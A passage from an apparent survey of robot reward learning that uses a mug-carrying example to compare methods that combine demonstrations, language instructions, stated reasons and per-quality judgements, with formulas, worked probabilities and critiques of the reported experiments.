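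The difference is easy to calculate for the version of the mug scene in which all four combinations of near and far are possible. A demonstrator with weights A and β = 2 avoids the laptop in 88% of motions. Suppose the reward is θ·φ and the mask wrongly excludes φ₁, the laptop feature. Adding noise to φ₁ changes the reward by ½|θ₁| on average, so the penalty is ½λ|θ₁|. The total loss is then smallest when the model predicts that the person avoids the laptop with probability 0.88 − λ/4. With λ = 0.8 this probability is 0.68, which corresponds to θ₁ = 0.38. The robot has learned a weaker preference than the true one, but it still prefers to avoid the laptop. Above λ ≈ 1.5 the weight drops to zero, and the penalty does as much damage as deletion. (These values apply only to this small example. Hwang and colleagues used λ = 10 in simulation and λ = 1 on the real robot, with many more states and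 inputs.)

It matters less if the language model makes the opposite mistake and keeps an irrelevant number. The network then has to learn from the demonstrations to ignore that number, as in ordinary IRL.

In simulation, the researchers compared the penalty and deletion with language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL), a baseline that gives the network the instruction but uses no mask. With true masks, both methods beat the baseline. With GPT-4o's masks, the penalty still worked well while deletion did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. One would expect this if additional demonstrations can correct for a wrongly penalised input but not a wrongly deleted one.

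### How much the mask helped

The researchers trained the network on 40 of the 242 simulated preferences, tuned it briefly on 30 others, and tested how often the learned reward picked the better of two unseen motions. Masked IRL did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference, and LC-RL needed about 4.7 times as much data to do equally well. That figure may be an average or a maximum, because the abstract says "up to" and the results section says "on average".

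In the test on a real Franka arm, two experts guided the robot by hand through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The network then chose the motion it scored highest from a set of test motions. Hwang and colleagues measured regret, the gap in true reward between the chosen motion and the best one in the set. With GPT-4o's masks, regret was 44.8% lower than LC-RL's, and with true masks it was 59.4% lower, so mistakes in the masks reduced the improvement. The demonstrations contained the imperfections of human movement, but the experts were following preferences set for the experiment, so the result is little evidence of how well untrained people would put their own preferences into words.

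### Repairing an unclear instruction

People often give incomplete instructions, such as "stay away", which doesn't say what to avoid, or "table", which doesn't say what to do about the table. Before computing a mask for such an instruction, Masked IRL uses another language model, GPT-5, to complete it. GPT-5 receives the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same endpoints, and has to explain how the demonstration differs from that path. If the person said "stay away" and lifted the mug higher above the table than necessary, the completed instruction should be "stay away from the table".

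The idea of explaining a demonstration by contrast comes from *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024). Its method, ALGAE, compares the demonstration with the motion the robot currently rates highest. Comparing it with the shortest path is simpler, since the robot can compute that path before learning any reward.

Hwang and colleagues tested the repair on six preferences: near to or far from the table, the laptop or the person. A program generated the ambiguous instructions by omitting either the object or the direction. GPT-5's answers included the right instruction in 76.4% of cases. Judging by the design, I estimate that a random guess would have one chance in three of being right when the object was missing and one in two when the direction was missing, or about 42% overall if both omissions were equally common.

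The clarified instructions also led to better masks:

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

Precision is the share of marked numbers that are relevant, recall is the share of relevant numbers that the model marked, and F1 combines the two. Clarification helped mainly by stopping the language model from marking irrelevant numbers. Recall fell slightly, although the researchers describe all the scores as improving. Clear instructions still gave the best masks, so adding "from the laptop" is worthwhile when a person can easily do it.

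On preferences outside the training set, Masked IRL with clarified instructions picked the better motion 21.4% more often than LC-RL with ambiguous ones. Both the masking and the clarification contributed to this gain. The comparison also somewhat favours clarification, because the researchers ran GPT-5 five times and trained on the most accurate set of answers, whereas a robot in someone's home would have no correct answers to check each set against.

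### When a language model supplies the features

Masked IRL selects from a fixed list of state variables. Other methods use a language model to write the features, which could help with the charging cable that the robot had no feature for.

In *ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2024), a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, receives a task description, the simulator's code and pictures of a demonstration. It writes a list of features as Python code. IRL then finds the weights by repeatedly training the robot and changing θ in the direction of

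φ(demonstrations) − φ(robot's own motions)

For example, if the demonstrator keeps the mug higher than the robot does, IRL increases the weight on height. Chen and colleagues use IRL to set the weights because language models are poor at setting such trade-offs. After training, the vision-language model receives the feature totals for the demonstrations and for the robot's motions, and revises the features whose totals differ.

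On nine simulated tasks, ELEMENTAL scored 42.3% higher on average than Eureka, an earlier method in which a language model writes the whole reward function from text. This average counts one task on which Eureka produced no working code as a 100% improvement. On a task in which a four-legged robot runs and three variants of it, the average advantage was 41.3%, or about 47% on the variants alone. Trained programs supplied five demonstrations per task, and the tasks had fixed goals such as running or opening a cabinet. The results are good evidence that demonstrations set weights better than a language model does, but they don't test whether the method can find out what a particular person prefers.

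The revision step can also miss a feature, because it compares the demonstrations with the robot's motions only on features that the model has already written. If none of them covers the cable, the feature totals can match exactly even though the robot drags the mug through the cable. ALGAE gives the language model the full trajectories, so a missing feature can show up as a difference that the existing features don't explain. The model names one feature that might explain the difference and writes code to compute it. IRL then sets the weights, and the process repeats until the robot's motion is close enough to the demonstration.

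Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE on a simulated arm carrying a coffee mug past a laptop and a person. When the missing feature was distance to the laptop, motions from ALGAE's learned reward scored 0.93 after the laptop had moved, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A reward learned from the raw state scored 0.38. When the missing feature was distance to the person, ALGAE scored 0.53, no better than a language model that wrote a reward without any demonstration. In these simulations, the program used the true features to decide when to stop, which a real robot couldn't do. The researchers add that the method works only when the language model's general knowledge agrees with what the user wants.

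### Hiding what the sentence leaves out

Language can also narrow a robot's attention without a reward function. In LGA, the method from *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), a language model selects the objects in the scene that are relevant to an instruction, and the program blanks out the rest of the image. The robot then learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, by imitating demonstrations in these simplified images. Language thus determines which objects are relevant, while the demonstration supplies the movement, including details that are awkward to describe, such as an exact angle of rotation.

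Blanking out objects is a hard mask, like the deletion that did poorly in Masked IRL, but it worked better here. The policies handled new colours and distracting objects better than ordinary imitation did, whether or not they also received the original image. However, the simulator supplied perfect outlines and names for the objects, and the instructions mentioned everything that mattered, as in "sweep the block without touching the pan".

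A person who says "throw away the can" may also want the robot to keep clear of electronics on the way, but given this instruction, LGA would mask a laptop out of the robot's view. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) uses the demonstrations to detect such omissions. Its method, PLGA, looks for two scenes that appear identical after masking but in which the person moved differently. In one example, the demonstrator walks straight over a shirt on the floor but goes around a drill. The language model then suggests a reason, such as "avoid electronics", and the program makes a new mask that keeps electronics visible. A Spot robot trained this way avoided a laptop even though no demonstration had contained one. In simulation, PLGA tended to do better than LGA, but the difference was statistically significant on only four of nine tasks.

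The methods therefore divide the work in different places:

| Method | From language | From the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Masked IRL | Which parts of the state matter | How they affect the reward, and what an unclear instruction refers to |
| ELEMENTAL | A list of features (with help from images of the demonstration) | The weights, and signs that the list needs revision |
| ALGAE | A name and code for a missing feature | The difference that the feature has to explain, and the weights |
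| LGA | Which objects stay visible | The movement |
| PLGA | Which objects stay visible, and a likely unstated preference | The movement, and signs that the sentence left something out |

### When both channels leave the same thing open

Demonstration and language complete each other when they are ambiguous about different things, but in the original mug scene both can be ambiguous about what to avoid. Suppose the person guides the arm along the wide path and says "stay away". The shortest path has features (0, 0) and the demonstration has (1, 1), so "away" could refer to the laptop, the person or both. If the remark means that the robot should not prefer to bring the mug near either one, neither weight can be negative. That rules out the weights (3, −2), which the demonstration alone allowed, but A, B and C all remain possible.

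The methods would deal with this in different ways:

- Masked IRL's prompt tells GPT-5 to return two instructions, "stay away from the laptop" and "stay away from the person". The network then trains on the same motion with each. It can learn a reward for either reading, but it still doesn't know which one the person meant, and neither instruction expresses C.
- ALGAE's prompt asks for the single most likely feature. The robot would end up with A or B, depending on what the language model considers usual.
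- ELEMENTAL starts with equal weights. If its features are the two distances, it starts at C, which already produces the wide path, so it has no reason to change them.

A robot could arrive at any of the three candidates from the same evidence, and the method's design, not the person, would determine which one. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) takes a more cautious approach to learning from corrections that people make while a robot or car is moving. When someone says "Stay away!" during a correction that involves both a puddle and a traffic cone, the language model can mark both as relevant but give only moderate confidence and propose a small change to the weights. This doesn't resolve the ambiguity, but it leaves room for later evidence to do so.

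The experiment on unclear instructions provides little evidence about this case, because each simulated user cared about only one object. GPT-5 returned 1.12 instructions on average, so it offered two readings only about one time in eight. The 76.4% success rate shows that a demonstration can often identify the one object a person has in mind, but it doesn't show that a demonstration can do so when the motion fits two objects equally well.

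The robot still needs a rearranged scene, a well-chosen comparison or a direct question to tell A from B. An interactive version of PLGA asks people to state their preference when the language model's guesses are too uncertain. Merker and colleagues' robot describes the feature it is unsure about and asks for another demonstration.

A harder problem arises when a person overlooks the same thing in both their demonstration and their language. The earlier demonstrator, who has the weights C but attends only to the laptop, moves like someone with the weights A and will probably talk about the laptop too. If they say "keep away from my laptop", Masked IRL will penalise any reward that depends on the person's position, which makes the robot more confident in A even though C is right.

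The robot can't tell from the demonstrator's movements or silence whether they are indifferent or inattentive. The simulations in Masked IRL could not reveal this problem because the instructions were based on the simulated users' true preferences, not on what a distracted person might mention. PLGA can discover an unspoken preference only if it changes how the person moves, but this demonstrator guides the arm the same way wherever the other person is standing.

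## What does language add to a comparison?

A choice between two motions shows which one a person prefers, but not why. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Masked IRL, illustrate this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* with a robot that has to pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every comparison, one box is large and red and the other is small and blue, and the person always prefers the motion that picks up the large one. A reward function that depends only on colour fits all these answers, so the robot may later reach for a small red box instead of a large blue one.

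The mug example has the same weakness, since a choice between the direct path and the wide one depends only on θ₁ + θ₂. If the person adds "because it stays away from my laptop", the robot can infer that distance to the laptop contributed more to the choice than distance to the person. This gives the robot information about θ₁ − θ₂, which together with the sum determines both weights.

### Asking which feature mattered most

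The simplest way to get a reason is to offer a list. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, had the robot follow each comparison with a second question, asking which feature was most responsible for the choice. They model the answer with another Boltzmann formula:

P(feature i | θ) = exp(β_F θᵢ |Δφᵢ|) / Σⱼ exp(β_F θⱼ |Δφⱼ|)

Here Δφᵢ is the difference between the two motions in feature i, and β_F is a separate rationality coefficient for this kind of answer. People are most likely to name a feature that has a large weight and also differs a lot between the motions. With β_F = 2, someone who prefers the wide path to the direct one and names the laptop changes the robot's belief as follows:

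| Candidate | Probability of choosing the wide path | Probability of naming the laptop | Belief before | Belief after both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: laptop only | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| B: person only | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| C: both | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The choice itself still has no effect, but the second question yields 0.32 bits of information on average. Comparing the path past the laptop with the path past the person would yield the same amount, but that comparison isn't possible in the original scene.

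The formula predicts that a person is less likely to mention a feature with a negative weight than one they don't care about, although a strong dislike is a good reason. When the researchers estimated β_F from people's answers, they used the absolute value of the weighted difference, which avoids this problem.

Basu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with seven hand-made features, such as speed and distance to other cars. Across 20 simulated users and up to 40 queries, the robot learned the reward more accurately when it also asked about features, even if the users' answers to those questions contained mistakes. In a pilot with a few real people, choices were also more reliable with feature questions, with an estimated rationality coefficient of 5.65 compared with 1.6 without them. At those values, a person choosing between two motions whose rewards differ by 1 would pick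 the better one 99.6% of the time with feature questions and 83% without.

The extra question may have made people think harder, but when the robot was going to ask about features, it also chose pairs that differed in fewer of them, which are easier to compare. In a later lab study, participants preferred the driving style the robot had learned with feature questions.

People also reveal something about their preferences by which features they leave out. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked users to choose between two mushrooms, to compare them feature by feature ("Do you prefer the color of mushroom A or mushroom B?"), and to say which features mattered. They assume that any feature a user doesn't mention is irrelevant to the choice. Their program swaps the values of those features between the two mushrooms, keeps the user's answer, and adds the result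 to the training data.

Suppose someone prefers the wide path, (1, 1), to the direct one, (0, 0), and mentions only the laptop. Swapping the other feature between the two paths produces a new answer, in which (1, 0) beats (0, 1). This comparison wasn't possible in the original scene. With more features, one remark produces many such answers. If there are five features and the person mentions one, the other four can be swapped in 15 combinations.

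In mushroom foraging and flight booking tasks, the program learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than it needed with choices alone. A behavioural experiment found no significant increase in the effort of answering. However, this method and feature queries both need a list of features that people can name, and both assume that the reward is a sum of contributions from those features. Peng and colleagues note that preferences don't always break down this way, since someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size.

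### Saying how a motion should change

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, do without the list of features and without the second motion. The person watches one motion and says how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove". The robot first has to learn what such a sentence means as a change in a trajectory, and it does so before it meets the person:

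1. The researchers collect pairs of trajectories, τ_A and τ_B, each with a sentence ℓ that describes how τ_B differs from τ_A. The sentence doesn't express a preference. "Move faster" is a correct label whenever τ_B is faster, even if nobody would want that.
2. A neural network turns each trajectory into a vector φ(τ), and a pretrained language model called T5 turns the sentence into a vector ψ(ℓ) of the same length. The vector φ(τ) takes the place of the feature list, but the network learns it from data.
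3. Training adjusts both networks so that the sentence's vector points in the same direction as the difference between the trajectories.

The loss for step 3 is:

L_align = −log σ(ψ(ℓ)·(φ(τ_B) − φ(τ_A))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Another term keeps the length of the trajectory vectors to about 1 or less and that of the sentence vectors close to 1, so a sentence conveys the direction of a change but little about its size. For new trajectory pairs and sentences, the trained vectors agreed in direction 84.9% of the time in one simulated environment and 82.9% in another, compared with 50% for guessing.

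To learn a reward, the robot shows a motion τ, receives a remark ℓ, and adds the two vectors. The result, φ(τ) + ψ(ℓ), represents an imaginary motion τ̂ that follows the remark. The robot assumes that the person prefers τ̂ to the motion it showed. It also assumes that they prefer τ̂ to what other remarks would have produced, because they could have made any of those remarks and chose this one. If τ̃ is the imaginary motion for some other remark, the loss is:

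L = −log P(τ̂ preferred to τ) − δ · average over other remarks of log P(τ̂ preferred to τ̃)

Both probabilities come from the Bradley-Terry model, and δ sets the weight of the second term. For the mug, suppose the robot shows the direct path, (0, 0), and the person says "move farther from the laptop", with the vector (1, 0). The only other possible remark is "move farther from me", with the vector (0, 1). If the robot treats both comparisons as evidence, with δ = 1 and β = 2, its beliefs become:

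| Candidate | Improved motion beats the one shown | Improved motion beats the other remark's | Belief after the first comparison | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: laptop only | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| B: person only | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| C: both | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Most of the information comes from the remark the person didn't make. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, the two terms together also worked better than either alone.

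Neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) is possible in the original mug scene, so the robot has learned from a comparison it couldn't have shown the person. This works only if the two remarks have separate vectors. If all the pretraining pairs came from that scene, every difference between trajectories would lie along the same line, and "farther from the laptop" and "farther from me" would get the same direction. The method moves the problem of correlated features from the person's feedback to the pretraining data, where an engineer can solve it once for all users by rearranging the objects on the table.

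The robot can also use a remark without learning a reward by picking the stored motion whose difference from the current one best matches ψ(ℓ). In simulation, this steadily improved the motions but did not reach the best ones. Each step ignores all earlier remarks, so the robot can alternate between two good motions.

The original method shows motions at random. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, choose the motion with the highest information gain, as in the improved version of DemPref, but with a remark as the answer instead of a choice. This requires a prediction of what someone with weights θ would say about a given motion. The researchers assume a linear reward, with θ and the trajectory vectors all of about length 1. The best possible motion then has the same vector as θ, and the model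 is:

P(ℓ | τ, θ) ∝ ψ(ℓ)·(θ − φ(τ))

People tend to name the change that leads most directly from the motion they saw to the one they want. The expression for this tendency is negative when a remark leads the wrong way, so it is only a rough stand-in for a probability. The robot samples possible weights and remarks, scores the available motions, and shows the one that scores highest. After collecting the remarks, it trains a neural network on them to serve as its final reward.

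### What people thought of comparative language

Both teams report the same experiment comparing remarks with pairwise comparisons. Ten people taught a WidowX arm to take a spoon off a wall while avoiding a pan on the stove. Each person gave 20 remarks and answered 20 pairwise comparisons. Half the people began with remarks and the other half with comparisons. After every five answers, they rated the motion that the learned reward ranked highest.

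Comparative language scored 23.9% higher on average than comparisons in the survey afterwards. Each language query took 11.3% less time, even though people had to type their remarks, because they watched one motion instead of two. Ratings during the session also favoured language (p < 0.05), although they dipped between the fifth and tenth remarks. Nine people were satisfied with the time efficiency of language, and only one with that of comparisons. However, eight people found comparisons convenient, while six found language convenient.

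A separate group of ten people compared motions chosen by information gain with motions chosen at random. Survey scores were 8.31% higher with information gain, but the difference was not significant (p < 0.33). Hirota and colleagues point out that there were only 32 motions to choose from, so 20 random picks covered most of the useful ones.

These studies are small, and the robot that learned from comparisons drew its pairs at random, so they don't show that language would beat well-chosen comparisons. The instructions also suggested remarks such as "move faster", "avoid the pan better" and "be more adept at picking up the spoon". These match the three features the researchers had used to build the pretraining sentences, so the robot rarely had to handle a remark about anything else. The researchers say their model is limited to objects that appeared in pretraining, and that people also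 make vaguer remarks, such as "Be careful around that stove."

### Splitting a motion along the stated reason

ReCouPLe, the method of Hwang and colleagues, keeps the pairwise choice and adds a reason in the person's own words. T5 turns the description of the task into a vector θ, which serves as the reward weights, and turns the reason into a vector ψ. Both stay fixed. A second network learns to turn trajectories into vectors φ(τ), and the reward is θ·φ(τ). The method then splits each trajectory's vector into a part along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

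φ∥(τ) = (φ(τ)·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

φ⊥(τ) = φ(τ) − φ∥(τ)

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = θ·φ∥(τ) and r⊥ = θ·φ⊥(τ). Training pushes r∥ to explain the person's choice by itself, using the Bradley-Terry model. The two variants of ReCouPLe differ in what they require of the remainder:

- ReCouPLe-EC requires r⊥ to be equal for the two motions, and penalises the squared difference.
- ReCouPLe-IC requires only that the preferred motion's advantage in r∥ be larger than its advantage in r⊥. It also keeps the ordinary comparison loss on the total reward.

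A final term stops the network from moving the whole reward into r∥, because a motion may have valuable properties that this reason doesn't mention.

In the mug example, take ψ = (1, 0) as the vector for "it stays away from the laptop". The wide path then has an advantage of θ₁ over the direct path in r∥ and of θ₂ in r⊥. The EC variant pushes θ₂ to zero, which leads to candidate A. The IC variant favours θ₁ > θ₂, so the person's position can still count for something. (ReCouPLe adjusts φ instead of θ, but the effect on the reward is the same.)

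### The colour-swap tests

The researchers tested ReCouPLe on simulated tasks with a large and a small cube, where the arm had to move the larger one. In training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others, and the reason was always that the cube is larger. They then swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward still ranked the right motion higher. Averaged over the tasks, the results were:

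| Reward model | Two tasks, object data | Four tasks, object data | Two tasks, images | Four tasks, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, separate model per task | 69% | 81% | 39% | 32% |
| Choices only, shared model | 71% | 86% | 42% | 71% |
| Reasons as an extra training signal, no split | 71% | 85% | 55% | 89% |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 88% | 88% | 85% | 99% |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 72% | 82% | 68% | 99% |

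"Object data" means the network received each cube's size, colour and position as numbers. With images, the models trained on choices alone often scored below 50%, which is worse than guessing and suggests they had learned to prefer a colour. ReCouPLe-EC did best overall. Its largest improvement with object data was on picking up a cube, where the score rose from 54% to 82%, or about 1.5 times. But with four tasks and object data, it was only about two points ahead of the shared model without reasons, and the IC variant scored lower than that model.

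Reasons can also make up for a shortage of comparisons. With 200 comparisons per task, ReCouPLe-EC reached 73% on picking up a cube, while the shared model without reasons reached 69% with 2,000. The person doesn't have to explain every choice. When the researchers kept reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy on this task fell from 82% to 78%.

The word "larger" can't separate size from colour by itself. The trajectory network starts untrained, so in a single task where the larger cube is always red, it could just as well place redness along the reason's vector. A second task in which the larger cube is blue prevents this, because only size fits the reason in both tasks. This would explain why more variety in the tasks also helped the shared model that received no reasons. As with comparative language, the data must include cases where the correlated features don't occur together,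 but with a shared reason those cases can come from a different task.

Shared reasons can also help with new tasks. The training tasks were pushing an object, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it over a wall, and the test task was lifting it without a wall. ReCouPLe-EC ranked 66.3% of new pairs correctly and ReCouPLe-IC 62.7%, compared with 54.7% for choices alone. The improvement is modest, given that guessing would score 50%. Policies trained with ReCouPLe's rewards succeeded up to twice as often on new tasks as those trained with the baselines' rewards.

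No people took part in any of these experiments. In the cube tasks, a program always chose the motion with the larger cube and gave the same reason. In the lifting and pushing tasks, it computed how much each part of the true reward contributed to the choice, then picked a matching sentence partly at random, favouring the largest contributions. It therefore sometimes gave a secondary reason, and could name a quality in which the preferred motion was worse. When the researchers replaced the single reason in the cube tasks with 16 paraphrases, accuracy on picking up a cube rose from 82% to 87%, so the method doesn't depend on one fixed wording.

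### Judging one quality at a time

The methods so far use language to work out the reasons for one overall choice, but sometimes that choice is hard to make. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that has to put toast on a plate. One motion uses the spatula but drops the toast, while another delivers the toast with the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic. People can easily say which motion is cleaner and which handles the toast better, but they may not know which is better overall.

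In Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), a person watches videos of two complete motions, names the qualities worth comparing, and says which motion is better on each. These qualities, or axes, can be anything from speed to hygiene. A vision-language model receives the video and the name of an axis, and learns a separate score for each:

L = −Σ log P(preferred motion beats the other | axis)

The sum covers every pair and every axis the person judged for that pair, and the probability again follows the Bradley-Terry model. FPL keeps these scores separate instead of merging them into one reward. It trains a policy that receives the name and score of each axis as text, such as "speed: 0.5, hygiene: −2.1", and learns to reproduce the motion that earned those scores. After training, the user asks for high scores. The robot can also perform the task, collect judgements of its new motions, and train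 again.

Torne and colleagues tested FPL on a Franka arm, with 20 attempts per method on each task:

| Task | FPL | Overall choices | Imitation of demonstrations and successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Put toast on a plate | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

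People who gave overall choices provided about as many labels as those who judged separate axes, except on the shorts, where matching the number would have taken too long. FPL's advantage therefore doesn't come simply from having more labels. Judging separate axes was also about 1.85 times faster per label, because people could give several answers after watching one pair of videos.

The last task favours FPL by design, because the other methods provided no way to specify which of the three bowls the robot should use. Without that task, FPL's lead over the next-best method shrinks from 38 to 33 percentage points, which is still large.

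Keeping the axes separate also let the robot combine qualities that no demonstration had combined. In a simulated task, the demonstrations placed a nut quickly on the left peg or slowly on either peg. When asked for the right peg and high speed, FPL placed the nut there faster than any demonstration had.

The "freeform" part has had limited testing. The researchers set the axes in advance for three of the four real tasks, and the simulations used fixed axes without language. People clearly chose their own axes only on the toast task, where they produced 41 different labels for about six topics, including several ways of saying "fast".

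If the mug must pass either the laptop or the person, separate judgements will show that one path is better for the laptop and the other is better for the person, but not which matters more. The other methods try to work this out, but FPL doesn't estimate the weights θ₁ and θ₂, so someone has to express the trade-off through the scores they request. This is useful for adjusting the robot's behaviour from day to day, but it doesn't help the robot work out an unstated priority.

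### What each method needs beforehand

None of these methods can start from a sentence alone:

| Method | Needed before the person gives feedback | What the person provides |
|---|---|---|
| Feature queries and pragmatic feature preferences | Features that a program can measure and a person can name | A choice and the features that mattered |
| Comparative language | Trajectory pairs with sentences describing their differences | A remark about one motion |
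| ReCouPLe | A language model, and tasks in which the misleading features vary | A choice and a reason |
| FPL | A pretrained vision-language model and robot policy, and usually demonstrations | A choice on each axis |

For the spoon task, the pretraining set for comparative language contained 321 trajectories and 496 sentences. The researchers wrote the original sentences around hand-made features and used GPT-3.5 to produce variations. The finished robot doesn't need the features, but a person still had to choose which ones the sentences would describe, such as speed and distance to the pan.

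The methods also differ in how much feedback they need from each person. After pretraining, the comparative language method learned from 20 remarks by one person. ReCouPLe used 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons per task in its main experiments with object data, and FPL used between 239 and 325 pairs of videos for each real task. Collecting that many comparisons is realistic for teaching a robot what most people want, but few people would answer that many questions to teach it their own preferences, such as how to carry their mug.

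### When the reason is incomplete or untrue

All of this assumes that the stated reason is a good guide to the preference. Suppose someone has weights C, so they care equally about the laptop and themselves. The feature-query model works well if they sometimes name one and sometimes the other, because it predicts mixed answers under C. But people may name whatever they notice first. If this person prefers the wide path three times and says "laptop" every time, the robot's belief in A rises to 0.84 and its belief in C falls to 0.15.

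Methods that treat silence as evidence make a bigger mistake. The pragmatic method would generate an answer in which this person prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1), although they are indifferent. ReCouPLe-EC would push the weight on their own safety towards zero. ReCouPLe-IC leaves more room for unmentioned preferences, and did better than EC in tests with varied reasons and a misleading background colour. In FPL, a missing judgement has no effect on the score for that axis. But users can control only the axes the policy was trained on, so they can't control a quality that nobody ever names.

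An untrue reason is harder to recover from. Suppose someone with weights B wants the mug kept away from themselves, but feels silly about being nervous and says they are worried about the laptop. The robot's belief in A rises to 0.59. In a rearranged scene, the person picks the path past the laptop, which contradicts what they said. The beliefs in A, B and C become 0.23, 0.23 and 0.54, so the robot concludes that both objects matter, which is neither what the person said nor what they want. B becomes the most likely candidate only after three such choices in a row, whereas one would have been enough without the false reason.

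The robot could recover faster if its model allowed for reasons that are systematically wrong. The feature-query model treats the choice and the reason as independent once θ is known, so it treats a wrong reason as a random error. It also risks counting the same evidence twice when it combines the choice and the reason. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy, and suggest asking for them only when they would be most informative.

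## How can a robot find out which preferences it has not understood?

People can't explain a preference they aren't thinking about. The earlier demonstrator, for example, attends only to the laptop. The robot therefore has to find the missing preferences itself, and Merker and colleagues developed Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ) for this. With ASQ, the robot looks for features that the person probably neglected in the demonstrations, names them in a sentence, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

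### Spotting neglect from variation

When people attend to a feature, its value changes little from one demonstration to the next. Someone who is careful about the laptop keeps the mug at roughly the same distance from it every time. If they aren't thinking about their own distance from the mug, that distance depends on whatever else they are doing with the arm, so it varies widely. ASQ measures this with the ordinary sample variance of each feature over n demonstrations:

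σᵢ² = Σⱼ (φᵢ(τⱼ) − average of φᵢ)² / (n − 1)

A feature's variance is hard to interpret by itself, because distances and uprightness have different scales and a cramped table leaves less room for variation than an empty one. So the robot compares each variance with two reference distributions, one for demonstrators who attend to the feature and one for demonstrators who ignore it.

Merker and colleagues build these distributions in simulation. Four features have 16 subsets, and for each subset a program generates 20 demonstrations that depend strongly on the features in the subset (β = 80) and not at all on the rest (β = 0). The researchers pick 10 of the 20 at random, calculate the variance of each feature, and repeat this 500 times. They fit a chi-squared distribution, a standard curve for sample variances, to the results.

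With these curves, the robot can score every possible set S of underspecified features:

P(S | variances) ∝ P(S) × product over i of P(σᵢ² | feature i ignored if it is in S, attended to if not)

It then picks the most probable set.

The numbers in this example are invented. A person guides the mug across the table five times, and each time the robot records the mug's average distance from the laptop and from the person. For both distances, the reference variance averages 40 cm² when demonstrators attend to the feature and 120 cm² when they ignore it. The likelihoods come from chi-squared curves with four degrees of freedom, scaled to those averages.

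| | Laptop | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in each demonstration (cm) | 26, 34, 28, 32, 30 | 20, 40, 30, 50, 35 |
| Average (cm) | 30 | 35 |
| Sum of squared deviations (cm²) | 40 | 500 |
| Variance (cm²) | 40 / 4 = 10 | 500 / 4 = 125 |
| Likelihood if attended to | 0.0152 | 0.0006 |
| Likelihood if ignored | 0.0024 | 0.0043 |

If all four sets are equally probable beforehand, the probability is 76.0% that the person neglected only their own distance, 11.8% that they neglected both distances, 10.6% that they neglected neither and 1.6% that they neglected only the laptop's. The robot would ask about the person's distance. This set still has a 24% chance of being wrong, but ASQ keeps only the most probable set and treats it as correct from then on.

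### Removing features that don't matter

A robot that also measured its distance to every apple and fork on the table would find that most of these distances vary widely, because nobody cares about them. Asking about each one would waste the person's time. The extra distances would also slow down the calculation, because each added feature doubles the number of possible subsets, so eight features have 256.

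Merker and colleagues therefore use a language model, GPT-5.2, to remove irrelevant features before looking at the variances. They give it a description of the task and a list of all the features, and ask for each feature whether a typical person would expect a clearly bad outcome if the robot ignored it. They instruct the model to treat a feature as irrelevant if this is unclear.

### Weighting the old and new demonstrations

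The robot now tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. Their attention in the new demonstrations should differ from their attention in the old ones. ASQ accounts for this with the separate βᵢ for each feature introduced earlier, but uses a different list of values for each set of demonstrations:

| Feature | β in the initial demonstrations | β in the new demonstrations |
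|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | high | low |
| Flagged as underspecified | low | high |

The reward weights θ are the same for both sets, because the person's preferences haven't changed. The robot looks for the θ that makes this total as small as possible:

−Σ log P(τ | θ, β_initial) over the initial demonstrations − Σ log P(τ | θ, β_new) over the new ones

The mug example shows what happens without the separate lists. The demonstrator has the weights C, (½, ½), and all four combinations of near and far are possible. At first they attend only to the laptop, with β = (4, 0), so they keep the mug away from the laptop in 88% of motions and away from themselves in 50%. When the robot asks how far the mug should be from them, their attention switches to β = (0, 4) and the percentages swap.

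Suppose the robot has ten initial demonstrations and three new ones, in exactly these proportions. Pooled, they avoid the laptop 79% of the time and the person 59% of the time. If the robot uses β = 4 for all of them, the best-fitting weights are 0.34 for the laptop and 0.09 for the person, so it concludes that the laptop matters almost four times as much as the person. With the right β for each set, it recovers the weights (½, ½).

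This relies on the person attending to each of the two features equally strongly when focusing on it. If the robot's question made them extra careful, with β = (0, 6) instead of (0, 4), 95% of the new motions would avoid the person and the robot would estimate θ₂ as 0.75. Demonstrations alone can't reveal this error, because they constrain only the product βᵢθᵢ. To get around this, ASQ assumes a common value for high attention, which the researchers choose by testing on simulated users.

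### Targeted demonstrations in simulation

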